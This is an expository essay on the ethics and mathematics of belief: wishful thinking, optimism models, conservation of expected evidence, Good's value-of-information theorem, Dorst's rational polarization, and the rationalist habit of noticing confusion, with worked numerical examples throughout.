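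This is a fair criticism of Clifford, who treats error as the only danger. It has less force against someone who thinks in degrees of belief, because she can be 50 or 60 percent confident instead of choosing between believing and suspending judgement. How she feels about the two risks may affect how confident she has to be before she says she "believes" something, but it gives her no reason to raise her confidence from 50 to 60 percent. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, notes that recent philosophers distinguish the view that practical considerations are themselves reasons for belief from "pragmatic encroachment", the view that, roughly, they affect how much evidence a belief needs. James's point about the two risks fits the second view better.

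James argues more directly in another essay, in a passage reproduced in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps can escape from a ledge only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. Confidence will steady his feet, and he may succeed. But if he has just been reading *The Ethics of Belief* and feels that it would be sinful to act on an untested assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair, and fall.

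Suppose the climber would clear the gap nine times in ten if confident and three times in ten if doubtful. He would then be right to put his chances at 90 percent if confident and at 30 percent if doubtful. James is right that evidence about the ledge and the gap does not settle whether to be confident, and wanting to live is an excellent reason to be. But becoming confident does not break the rule about desire, because the climber's confidence, like the marathon runner's desire to finish, changes his chances and is therefore part of the evidence.

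This reply works only when the belief makes itself likely to be true. Rinard describes a patient who has about a 20 percent chance of recovering if she believes she will, and about a 5 percent chance if she does not. Believing quadruples her chances, but she will still probably die. Suppose her chance rises in a straight line from 5 percent when she has no confidence that she will recover to 20 percent when she is certain. Her confidence then matches her actual chance only at about 6 percent. If she keeps her belief accurate, her chance of survival is 14 percentage points lower than if she were certain.

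Rinard's figures are imaginary, and whether any illness behaves like this is a medical question. If one does, it would be hard to tell the patient that accuracy matters that much. Rinard's case is therefore still an objection to the claim that people should always believe what the evidence supports. But it doesn't change the evidence, so the patient's family should still plan on the basis that she has a 20 percent chance.

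Promises raise a similar problem. Suppose that half of all couples who sincerely promise to stay together end up divorced. The philosopher Berislav Marušić, whose argument Rinard reports, holds that people cannot sincerely promise to do something unless they believe they will do it. If so, a couple who know the figure have to go beyond the evidence to marry. Their promise is not further evidence, because the couples who divorced made it too. They can still point to anything else that sets them apart from those couples, or reject Marušić's premise and say that a sincere promise requires only a firm intention to keep it.

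### Boldness and perseverance

James's joke about the climber is unfair to Clifford in one respect. Clifford writes that people often have a duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence does not justify belief, partly because they get more evidence by acting. Acting boldly does not generally require a false belief about the odds. If the climber will certainly freeze if he stays on the ledge, he should jump whether his chance of making the jump is 90 percent or 30.

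Long projects make this question harder. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) discuss the capacity to keep going despite failure, injury and rejection. Such setbacks are evidence that a project will not succeed, yet people with grit often resist changing their minds. Morton and Paul argue that this resilience can be rational, both in how people act and in how they form beliefs, although many displays of it are not.

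Suppose a novelist starts out 50 percent confident that her book is good enough to be published. Each publisher independently rejects 90 percent of the books that are good enough and all of the books that aren't. One rejection should lower her confidence only to 47 percent, so she is nearly right to shrug it off. Ten rejections should lower it to 26 percent, but if she dismisses each one as too weak to matter, she will still be at 50 percent. Her resilience does no lasting damage if she keeps count of the rejections and occasionally reconsiders her confidence in light of all of them.

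She may also have good reason to continue at 26 percent. The next publisher has a 2.6 percent chance of accepting the book, so another submission is worthwhile if publication is worth more to her than about forty times the trouble of submitting. But she may find that she cannot keep working while believing her chances are this low, even though it would be worthwhile. Some evidentialists suggest that a person in this position should act on the assumption that she will succeed without believing it. Rinard replies that an assumption may not be enough, since an athlete might perform better only if she really believes that she will win.

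A false belief is therefore useful to someone only if she can't work wholeheartedly when she thinks success is unlikely. Its usefulness also depends on what she is persisting at. A gambler who keeps believing that a slot machine will pay out is no more likely to win, and Morton and Paul warn that ways of thinking that support grit may be irrational for people living in severe poverty or under oppression.

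### The pleasure of expecting good things

The climber and the athlete benefit because confidence improves their performance. The economists Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), consider a benefit that remains even when confidence doesn't affect the outcome. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so someone who overestimates her prospects is happier while she waits, but she also makes worse decisions. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the harm from those decisions limits how far people deceive themselves, whereas in Leahy's model of wishful thinking the limit comes from a direct penalty for moving away from the prior.

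In the version with two periods, a person's well-being is the average of what she expects and what she can really expect:

well-being = ½ × expected utility at the believed odds + ½ × expected utility at the true odds

Suppose the applicant's true chance of having the job is 25 percent and the job is worth 100 units of utility to her. If the firm has turned her down, she can still get another job worth 60, but only if she spends the weekend on applications, which lowers her utility by 15 units whatever happens. If she is rejected and has no second job, she gets nothing. Applying elsewhere has the higher expected utility if she puts her chance of having the first job below 75 percent.

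| Believed chance | Applies elsewhere? | Utility she expects | Utility at the true odds | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | yes | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 50% | yes | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| 74% | yes | 74.6 | 55 | 64.8 |
| 76% | no | 76 | 25 | 50.5 |
| 100% | no | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |

Up to 75 percent, optimism gives her a more pleasant weekend and does no harm, because she still sends the applications. Just above 75 percent, she stops sending them, and the harm is large. When a decision can vary by degrees, as when an investor chooses how many shares to buy, even a slight bias does some harm. But an unbiased investor would make the best possible decision, and a small step away from it makes very little difference. The harm therefore grows with the square of the bias, like the Brier penalty, while the pleasure grows in proportion to it. Brunnermeier and Parker conclude that a small optimistic bias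 typically increases a person's well-being.

They apply the model to investors who can bet on an asset or against it. In one example, the asset has a 75 percent chance of doing well, but in equilibrium no investor believes this figure. Instead, 78 percent of them believe the chance is 82 percent and buy the asset, while the others believe it is 38 percent and bet against it. Each group enjoys looking forward to its winnings.

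The formula leaves out disappointment and harm to other people. At 74 percent, the applicant expects about 20 units more than she will get on average, and if each missing unit hurt as much as a unit of anticipation pleased her, she would gain nothing. Clifford's shipowner felt untroubled and collected his insurance money, so a calculation that covered only his own well-being might justify his belief.

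The best amount of optimism can also be large. In the table, the best belief is almost three times the true figure. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes an extreme case in which a person can reach a target through effort, which is a burden, or through luck, which on average neither helps nor hinders her. If nothing else restrains her beliefs, she will convince herself that luck alone will get her to the target, make no effort, and look forward to a perfect result that on average she will not get.

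Yudkowsky's essay *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* argues that people who hope to choose their own biases can't make an informed choice: "You can't know the consequences of being biased, until you have already debiased yourself." For example, a driver who overrates his skill is happily unconcerned and doesn't wear a seat belt, until he crashes. To decide whether that happiness is worth the danger, he would need to know how well he really drives, and then he could no longer overrate himself.

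The applicant has the same difficulty. If her true chance is 25 percent, believing 74 percent is better for her than being certain. If it is 40 percent, certainty gives her 70 units of well-being and believing 74 percent gives her only 67.8. She has to know her true chance to choose the better illusion, and then forget it in order to believe the illusion.

Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this objection because the people in their model do not know that their beliefs are biased and cannot work out the true odds. Their theory could therefore explain why people are optimistic, but nobody could follow it as advice.

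Yudkowsky goes too far, however, in concluding that a person can only choose a bias blindly. Suppose the applicant has sent all her other applications and has nothing left to decide before Monday. Even without knowing her exact chances, she can tell that two days of overconfidence would do little harm. In this narrow case, the pragmatist's objection holds. But she would still need a way to acquire the belief on Saturday and drop it by Monday morning, when another firm may call with an offer she must accept or refuse on the spot.

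## Why evidence cannot be expected to favour one side

Someone who wants a claim to be true may hope that the next piece of evidence will support it, but she can't consistently expect it to raise her confidence on average. If she plans to update by Bayes's rule, the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals her prior. This theorem's name on LessWrong comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

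### The theorem and the witch trials

Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. The proof takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line holds because E either turns up or doesn't. The second holds because, by the definition of conditional probability, the probability that H and E are both true is the probability of E times the probability of H given E. A person who follows Bayes's rule will believe H to degree P(H | E) if she sees E and to degree P(H | not E) if she doesn't, so the second line is the average of her two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities.

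Suppose the job applicant has also applied to a second firm and puts her chances there at 30 percent. The firm invites to a team lunch 80 percent of the people it goes on to hire and 20 percent of those it turns down. Of 100 applicants in her position, 38 are invited, and 24 of those get the job. Of the 62 who are not invited, 6 get the job. An invitation would raise her confidence to about 63 percent, and the lack of one would lower it to about 10 percent. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of reaching it gives 0.24 and 0.06, which add up to her original 0.30. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay puts the theorem in terms of changes in confidence. In this example, a rise of about 33 points with a probability of 0.38 balances a fall of about 20 points with a probability of 0.62.

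A wish factor upsets this balance. If the applicant doubles her odds after either result, she will be at 77 percent with an invitation and 18 percent without one, for an average of 40 percent. Before hearing anything, she could have worked out that her estimate would rise by 10 points on average.

Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because they said witches try to appear virtuous. They treated fear in prison as a sign of guilt, and also calm, because they said witches put on a bold front. Someone who followed a single case would have heard only half of each argument, but Spee had met enough of the accused to see that nothing a woman did could count in her favour.

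Suppose a judge is 50 percent sure that a woman is guilty, and will be 70 percent sure whether or not she shows fear. His average posterior is 70 percent, but it should equal his prior of 50 percent, so his beliefs are inconsistent. If fear makes guilt more likely, calm has to make it less likely. If he ought to end up at 70 percent either way, he should have been 70 percent sure before he looked, and her behaviour gave him no evidence about her guilt. He could consistently treat both terror and perfect calm as signs of guilt only if some third reaction, such as ordinary nervousness, counted as a sign of innocence.

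Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the claim that a lack of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who accepts that argument has to treat an act of sabotage as evidence against the fifth column. He concludes that one can seek evidence only "to test a theory, not to confirm it", and says this is why scientists customarily write down their predictions before an experiment. The applicant can do this too, by writing down before Friday how a call would change her confidence and how silence would.

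She can still choose an enquiry that will probably favour her, but a favourable answer will then change her belief less, as it did for the applicants who stopped asking once they liked the answer.

### Older names and an argument for Bayes's rule

The theorem is a case of the law of iterated expectations. Probability theorists call a series of beliefs that obeys it a martingale, a term for a fair game, in which a gambler's expected fortune after the next round equals their current fortune. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, quote the mathematician Joseph Doob's description of learning as a fair "game man plays with nature".

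Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related idea, the reflection principle, in 1984. Suppose a woman asks how likely a claim is, assuming that tomorrow she will believe it to degree r. According to the principle, her answer today should be r. Averaging over all possible values of r gives the conservation of expected evidence.

Nobody should follow the reflection principle when they expect something other than learning to change their mind. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a brain worm that will make her update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. She has no reason to adopt now the beliefs the worm will give her.

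Beliefs can satisfy the theorem and still be badly wrong. If the applicant moves only half as far as she should, to 47 percent after an invitation and 20 percent without one, her average posterior is still 30 percent, as it would be if she never changed her mind.

Metodiev and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem to argue for Bayes's rule. They start from the idea that merely contemplating possible data adds no information, so it should not change one's beliefs. They require this to hold at the outset and after one learns any partial information about the data, such as that the first five results were successes. They then prove that Bayes's rule is the only way of responding to the complete data that meets these requirements, apart from differences in cases that have zero probability.

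The proof assumes that the person uses Bayes's rule to respond to the partial news. Metodiev and colleagues deny that this makes the proof circular, and they are right that the conclusion isn't simply one of the premises. But the proof mainly shows that someone who already uses Bayes's rule for less detailed news must also use it for the most detailed news. It is less useful to someone wondering whether to use the rule at all.

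### When the direction is predictable

The theorem is about the average change, which can differ from the most likely change. Suppose a man at a bus stop thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his bus has been cancelled. If it is running, it is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten minutes. There is a 92 percent chance that he will still be waiting after one minute, in which case his confidence in a cancellation will rise to 21.7 percent. There is an 8 percent chance that the bus will arrive, in which case his confidence will fall to zero. Weighted by these chances, the average is still 20 percent. He can be almost sure that the next minute will make him more pessimistic, but this gives him no reason to be more pessimistic now. If nine minutes pass without a bus, his confidence in a cancellation will have risen to 71 percent.

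Abram Demski, who writes on LessWrong, makes the same point in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). Someone who mostly believes a universal law can expect the next case to agree with it and raise her confidence slightly, while a counterexample would destroy that confidence. So a long run of small, welcome changes in belief does not by itself show wishful thinking. If firms usually send rejections quickly, an applicant who grows a little more hopeful each day that no rejection arrives may be updating correctly.

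Demski also points out that a test's "yes" can be trustworthy even if the test could not have given a "no". When Demski looks around and carefully considers whether this might be a dream, the answer is always "awake", since Demski almost never manages the check while dreaming. That answer is still good evidence of being awake, because the expected evidence balances between getting the answer and not getting it, and not doing the check counts as not getting it. This matters for people misled by their wishes. Someone who badly wants 8 + 8 to be 12 may avoid doing the sum, but if she does it, her wish is very unlikely to change the answer.

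Demski also warns against completely ignoring a one-sided speaker, such as the clever arguer in Yudkowsky's parable. That would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof because the mathematician had never looked for a disproof. Demski recommends working out how convincing a case one would expect from such a speaker, and updating on how the actual case differs. A weaker case than expected should lower one's confidence, even if its arguments look favourable in themselves.

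The opposite mistake is to reject a claim whenever the speaker can't give a reason for it. Demski argues that people can believe things for good reasons they can't put into words. If hearing a good reason would raise a listener's confidence, failing to hear one must lower it, but the speaker's assertion may already have raised it by more. A listener might go from 30 to 60 percent confidence when a knowledgeable friend makes the claim, then drop to 50 when the friend can't explain it, which still leaves her more confident than she was at the start.

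The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies the theorem to fears about artificial intelligence in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He rejects the idea that the direction of a change in belief should never be predictable, and asks how worried people will feel once they see advanced systems up close. Suppose a woman is certain that such systems will arrive and that she will put the chance of disaster at 40 percent when she sees them. If she trusts that reaction, she should be at 40 percent now. If she is at 10 percent because the danger doesn't yet feel real, she is waiting for a vivid experience to learn something she already knows. Carlsmith has come to give less weight to a gut feeling that doom is unlikely. But the argument works only if the later reaction is reasonable, because a person can also foresee that a frightening demonstration will make her more afraid than she should be.

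### Why free evidence is still worth having

The applicant has reason to look at the evidence even though it won't change her confidence on average, because she can expect it to bring her belief closer to the truth. If the second firm is going to hire her, her posterior will average 52 percent, and if it isn't, 20 percent. Both are closer than her current 30 percent. Since she doesn't know which case she is in, she weights the two averages by 0.3 and 0.7 and gets 30 percent again. But her expected Brier penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.14.

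More accurate beliefs also lead to better decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for someone who maximises expected utility, looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change the choice. Skyrms found that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published.

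Suppose the applicant can rent a flat near the second firm. Renting it is worth 60 units of utility to her if she gets the job and −40 if she doesn't. At 30 percent, renting has an expected value of −10, so if she has to decide now, she will turn the flat down and get zero. If she can wait to hear whether she is invited to lunch, she will rent the flat after an invitation and turn it down otherwise. The expected value of this plan is 0.24 × 60 − 0.14 × 40, or 8.8. If the flat were worth only 20 to her with the job, she would turn it down even after an invitation, so she would neither gain nor lose by waiting.

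The general proof rests on the same comparison. Let g(k, j) be the contribution that act j makes to her expected utility through the cases in which the evidence comes out as k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

On the left, she picks the best act for each result, whereas on the right she picks one act for all of them. She can't do worse on the left, because she can pick the same act for every result.

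Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the person is sure she will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act, and that getting the evidence does not alter the facts. Lighting a match to check that it is dry breaks the second condition, because it uses up the match. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as a sign of how things already are. In one puzzle, a person can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if the prediction was that the person would take it alone. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the closed box, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

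For the applicant, the assumption of Good's theorem most likely to fail is that looking at the evidence does her no harm. If bad news on Friday would spoil her weekend and she has nothing to decide before Monday, the theorem gives her no reason to look early.

### A test for real beliefs

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the theorem to check a series of stated probabilities without knowing what evidence the person saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty at a probability of p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

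Suppose someone is at 50 percent, and the next piece of evidence will move her to 80 or 20. The movement is 0.3², or 0.09, in both cases, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. In the lunch example, the movement averages 0.067, and uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.210 to 0.143.

The equality follows from the conservation of expected evidence. If p is her belief now and p′ is her next belief, then

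(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since p′ equals p on average, the right side averages zero. It is also zero whenever p is 0.5, so the test can't detect any fault in a step that starts from even odds. For example, someone who went from 50 percent to 80 regardless of the evidence would pass.

When movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, the person's beliefs tend to drift back towards 50 percent. This is typical of someone who overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before. Too little movement is typical of someone who underreacts to news or gives too much weight to what she already thinks.

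If the person eventually learns the truth, her expected total movement equals her initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 if she starts at even odds. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at even odds has at most a 5 percent chance of a total above about 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30 and 70 percent would exceed that. But a single series of beliefs is not enough to establish that someone moved too little. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and the risk each day is tiny, a sensible observer's confidence in him may rise gradually to certainty with hardly any total movement.

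Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Those whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable personal trait. Random errors in reporting a probability also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole 20 percent. A computer model's probabilities for baseball games moved slightly too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

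He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the starting beliefs of language models from 2024 and 2025 predicted how their stated beliefs would change as they reasoned. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, this tendency went with worse Brier scores.

The movement test is poorly suited to detecting wishful updating. By the formula above, someone whose beliefs drift upwards because of a wish will show too much movement when she starts below 50 percent and too little when she starts above it, and over many questions the two errors can cancel. A more direct test is to record what people want before the evidence arrives, then check whether their beliefs move in that direction on average. Over enough applications like the one to the second firm, this would detect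 an applicant with a wish factor of 2, because her confidence would rise by about 10 points on average.

Researchers using this kind of check also need to account for the prior, because the theorem averages over the results a person expects, while researchers can average only over the results that occur. If the second firm hires half of all applicants like her, someone who initially puts her chances at 30 percent and updates perfectly will become more hopeful on average, because she started too pessimistic. Someone who starts too hopeful will tend to become less so, even if she reads every piece of news slightly wishfully. Researchers can separate these cases by comparing final beliefs with what happened, or by giving people the right prior at the start.

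### When the meaning of the evidence is unclear

In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. He had no opinion on whether there is a sound distinction between statements true by virtue of meaning and statements true by virtue of fact. Most students at Oxford thought there was, and most at Harvard thought there wasn't. Cohen could therefore use his choice of university to predict what he would come to believe, even though the choice was no evidence about the distinction.

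The usual verdict on such a case is that Cohen should have expected to be irrational at one university or the other. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) argues instead that when evidence is ambiguous, a rational person can foresee which way her belief will move on average. He calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to think. Weak evidence need not be ambiguous. For example, a red marble may be only slight evidence of which urn it came from, even though a person can know exactly how strong that evidence is.

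Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. P_A_ET has a completion, "planet", while P_G_ER has none. She sees a string with a completion if a fair coin lands heads, and one without if it lands tails. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she is missing something obvious. Suppose she finds a word in half of the strings that have one.

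| What happens | Probability | Belief in heads, standard view | Belief in heads, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On the standard view, Haley learns only whether she found a word, so she should react the same way in the first two cases. In Dorst's model, a string that has a completion also looks subtly like a word, and Haley should respond to this resemblance even though she can't be sure whether she has seen it. The beliefs in Dorst's model are at least as accurate as the standard ones in every row. Dorst also proves that, before she starts, Haley should prefer to base her decisions on these later beliefs. They therefore keep the benefit described by Good's theorem, although they violate the conservation of expected evidence.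 Dorst proves that an update can do both only when the evidence is ambiguous.

Dorst then tested whether people drift in this way. Some participants saw strings that could be completed when a coin landed heads, and others saw them when it landed tails. After participants had searched for completions for four separate coins, their average confidence in heads was 57.7 percent in one group and 36.3 percent in the other. Other participants drew marbles from urns instead. This evidence was also strong in one direction and weak in the other, but its meaning was clear, and these participants' beliefs drifted apart significantly less.

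The experiment shows that an observer can predict the drift but, as Dorst acknowledges, not that the participants could. It also doesn't show that the drift is rational, because underestimating one's own skill would have a similar effect. If Haley finds half of the words but thinks she finds only a quarter, her confidence will drop to 43 percent when she finds nothing and will average 57 percent overall. The urns don't exclude this explanation, because drawing a marble takes no skill.

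Critics reject the premise that a rational person can be unsure what her evidence supports. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that if the string strikes Haley as word-like, this impression is an observation. She can have a prior for how often it occurs when there is a word and when there isn't, and update on it as usual. The reply places all ambiguity in the prior and treats a foreseeable drift in belief as a sign of imperfect reasoning.

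The table shows why this premise matters. In Dorst's model, Haley is 67 percent confident that there is a word only when there is one she has missed. If she noticed her level of confidence and trusted herself to be rational, she could conclude that there was a word and become certain. Dorst answers that she may know how confident she is and still doubt that this is the right level of confidence, just as a humble person may doubt that she is humble. That is plausible for people, who often respond to hints they can't identify. It is harder to accept for an ideal reasoner, who would learn how reliable her hunches were and update on them.

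A comment under the LessWrong reply restates the disagreement as a bet. Haley now values a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails at 50 cents, but with the figures in the table, she expects to value it at 42 cents on average after the search. She can refuse to sell it for 42 cents in advance, but if a trader waits until after the search and pays whatever she then considers fair, she currently expects the trader to gain 8 cents a round. Dorst's result about decisions doesn't rule out this loss, because it covers choices among options fixed beforehand, while the trader's price depends on what she believes after the search.

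The drift grows when Haley does many searches. Her average confidence across the coins rises to about 58 percent, so she becomes almost certain that more than half of them landed heads. She started at 50 percent on that question and could foresee the change. Dorst concedes that this could not happen if she fully trusted her later beliefs. If she expects to finish 90 percent sure, she must also expect to be wrong nearly half the time. Dorst therefore requires only that each step improve her expected accuracy on the questions she should care about, and assumes that she forgets each string after the search. Every step meets this weaker requirement, but judged by her starting beliefs, the whole series can be expected to make her less accurate.

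Dorst uses this result to explain how the opinions of two friends who move to politically different places can drift apart without either friend being unreasonable. The result gives a possible mechanism, but someone who knows about the drift has good reason to correct for it. Haley, for example, knows that the coins are fair. If she notes this and how her searches tend to go, she can recognise at the end that she would expect an average of 58 percent from fair coins.

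Dorst's argument makes a foreseeable drift weaker evidence of wishful updating, because Haley's drift doesn't depend on what she wants. She moves towards heads because a word is easier to recognise than the absence of one. To test for wishful updating, a researcher could keep the puzzles the same and promise some participants money if the coin lands heads and others money if it lands tails. If the first group ends up more confident of heads than the second, and didn't search harder, the difference comes from the wish.

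## What it means to notice confusion

Haley's hunch that a string looks like a word is evidence, even though she can't say what it is based on. The second rationalist habit, noticing confusion, relies on another vague impression, that something doesn't fit. Yudkowsky introduces the habit in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* with a story about a time he ignored that impression.

### The man with chest pains

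Yudkowsky was in an internet chatroom when someone asked for medical advice for a friend. The friend had felt sudden chest pains and called an ambulance. The paramedics told him it was nothing and left. Now the pains were getting worse, and he wanted to know what to do.

The story puzzled Yudkowsky. He had read that homeless people in New York called ambulances just to get somewhere warm, and that paramedics had to take them to an emergency room every time for fear of a lawsuit. So paramedics should have taken a man with sudden chest pains to hospital at once. But Yudkowsky also remembered several occasions when symptoms had alarmed him but not his doctor, and the doctor had always been right. He replied that if the paramedics said it was nothing, it must be nothing, because they would have taken the man away at the slightest sign of danger. This explained the story, "though the fit still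 felt a little forced". The same person later said that the friend had made the whole thing up.

The first of Yudkowsky's two morals is that a model is useful for what it rules out. His belief that paramedics must take anyone with chest pains to hospital ruled out the story, or nearly did. His belief that medical staff are always right allowed the story, but it would equally have allowed the opposite one, in which the paramedics rushed the man to hospital. When Yudkowsky switched to the second belief, he resolved the conflict only by giving up his prediction. He writes, "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge."

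The probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to 100 percent. If it assigns 99.5 percent to the paramedics taking the patient, it can assign only 0.5 percent to their leaving him behind.

The second moral is that the feeling of forcing an explanation to fit is itself evidence. Yudkowsky had all the information he needed, noticed the strain, and ignored it. He wishes the feeling came as a siren and a neon sign reading "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong". One commenter rightly objects that the sign omits a third possibility. Most models deal in probabilities, so an improbable event can happen even if the model is right and the story is true.

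### From a prediction to a search

The habit has five steps, and a person can fail at any of them:

1. She has a prediction, which need not be conscious. The philosophers Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, imagine meeting a pink elephant in the botanical garden they walk through every day. The possibility had never crossed their minds, but they still expected not to meet one.
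2. She sees or hears something that her model makes improbable.
3. She has a faint feeling that something is off, or that her explanation is forced.
4. She pays attention to the feeling instead of letting it pass.
5. She looks for alternatives, including a false report and a faulty model, and asks how strongly each would have led her to expect what she heard.

Someone who knows nothing about ambulances fails at the first step, since the chatroom story contradicts nothing she believes. Yudkowsky noticed the problem but settled for the first explanation that came to mind. A commenter suspects that politeness held him back, because saying what he thought would have meant telling a stranger that his friend was lying. Another commenter proposes a gentler way to raise the matter, by asking, "Are you sure your friend told you everything?"

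The same discussion describes two other kinds of confusion besides the confusion about a fact in this story. In the first, a person tries to use an idea she thought she understood. For example, she can talk fluently about lift and Newton's third law, but then finds that her explanation of why a plane goes up would explain equally well why it goes down. In the second, she can't find a fault in an argument but still hesitates to accept its conclusion. The first kind is a good test of the claim that a model is useful for what it rules out. The second is harder to act on, because she may have half noticed a flaw or may just find the conclusion unfamiliar.

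### Uncertainty, doubt, curiosity and surprise

A person can be uncertain without being confused. Before tossing a fair coin, she is completely uncertain about the result, but neither heads nor tails will confuse her. Confusion depends on having expected something else. Doubt is low confidence in a particular claim. Yudkowsky would have doubted his friend's honesty if he had considered it, but while he was merely confused, he had not yet picked out a claim to doubt. Curiosity is a wish to find something out, and it doesn't require anything unexpected. Anyone might be curious whether a locked box contains a diamond.

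Confusion and surprise are harder to separate. In *Surprise, Curiosity, and Confusion Promote Knowledge Exploration*, Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues (2019) gave people twenty trivia statements, some based on common misconceptions, such as "Ketchup is an American invention". Participants judged whether each statement was true, rated their confidence, learned at once whether they were right, and rated their feelings from 1 to 5. Among the 169 online participants, confusion averaged 1.2 after right answers and 2.0 after wrong ones, and it was higher the surer they had been of a wrong answer. Surprise and curiosity followed the same pattern, whereas pride and shame depended more on whether the answer was right. Statements that surprised a person also tended to confuse them, with a correlation of 0.66. However, the feedback in this study made every mismatch between belief and fact obvious, while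 people in the chatroom got no such feedback until it was too late.

Surprise often ends as soon as a person has an explanation, while confusion lasts until she has a good one. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, the cognitive scientists Foster and Keane nevertheless treat surprise as a sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. On this account, Margaret Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's because her age and declining health explained it immediately. In their eight experiments, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people judged it to be. Partial explanations lowered their surprise, and having to come up with several explanations instead of one raised it. Their account of surprise is close to Yudkowsky's forced fit.

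If they are right, the feeling is useful but easily distorted. A hint that brings an explanation to mind more quickly will weaken the feeling, even if it makes the explanation no more probable. People who are good at inventing explanations may therefore feel less confused than they should, as may people who hear a false rumour that is easy to follow. Munnich and Ranney (2019), in *Learning From Surprise*, warn of the opposite error, a tendency to equate difficulty with implausibility, even though a correct proof may be very hard to follow.

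### Why a mixed run of tosses is not surprising

Any exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. A run of 20 heads is no more improbable than a particular jumble of heads and tails, yet only the run of heads would make most people inspect the coin. So improbability alone can't explain their confusion.

The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an improbable event is surprising only if it casts serious doubt on the assumptions that made it seem improbable. This happens when an initially implausible alternative would have made the event likely. Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times in a row, and the chance that it has two heads was one in 10,000 before the tosses. A two-headed coin is certain to produce this run, while a fair coin has about one chance in a million, so the coin is now about 105 times as likely to be two-headed as fair. A particular jumbled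 sequence of 20 heads and tails is just as improbable for a fair coin, but it rules out a two-headed coin, and no other serious hypothesis predicts it.

Someone could invent a hypothesis that predicts the jumble, such as that a conjuror controls the coin and loves that exact sequence. But they would be choosing the conjuror's favourite after seeing the result, which is another way of forcing a fit. If each of the million possible sequences is equally likely to be the favourite, the conjuror hypothesis gives the jumble the same one-in-a-million probability as a fair coin does, so the result doesn't change the odds between them.

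Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, finds two ideas in Horwich's proposal. One is that the event makes the background assumptions less credible, and the other is that a rival hypothesis would explain the event. Baras separates them with numerical examples. In one, confidence in the assumptions falls from 90 percent to 50 percent, although the event would have had a probability of only 0.5 percent if they were false. In another, a rival hypothesis gives the event a probability of 90 percent, but the rival's own probability rises only from 0.1 percent to 9 percent because it was so implausible beforehand. The first idea matters more for noticing confusion, because a person can have good reason to doubt her model before she has a good replacement. Baras adds that she may reasonably doubt it before she has thought of any alternative, a situation that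 Bayes's rule can't represent.

Baras rejects both ideas as accounts of a special property that makes some events "call for explanation". He argues that if we count only rival hypotheses with a reasonable prior, Bayes's theorem already justifies believing them, and the event's being striking adds nothing. This is a problem for philosophers who want strikingness to be a separate reason for belief, but not for the rationalist habit of noticing confusion, which uses the feeling only as a rough sign that some likelihoods are low and others may be higher.

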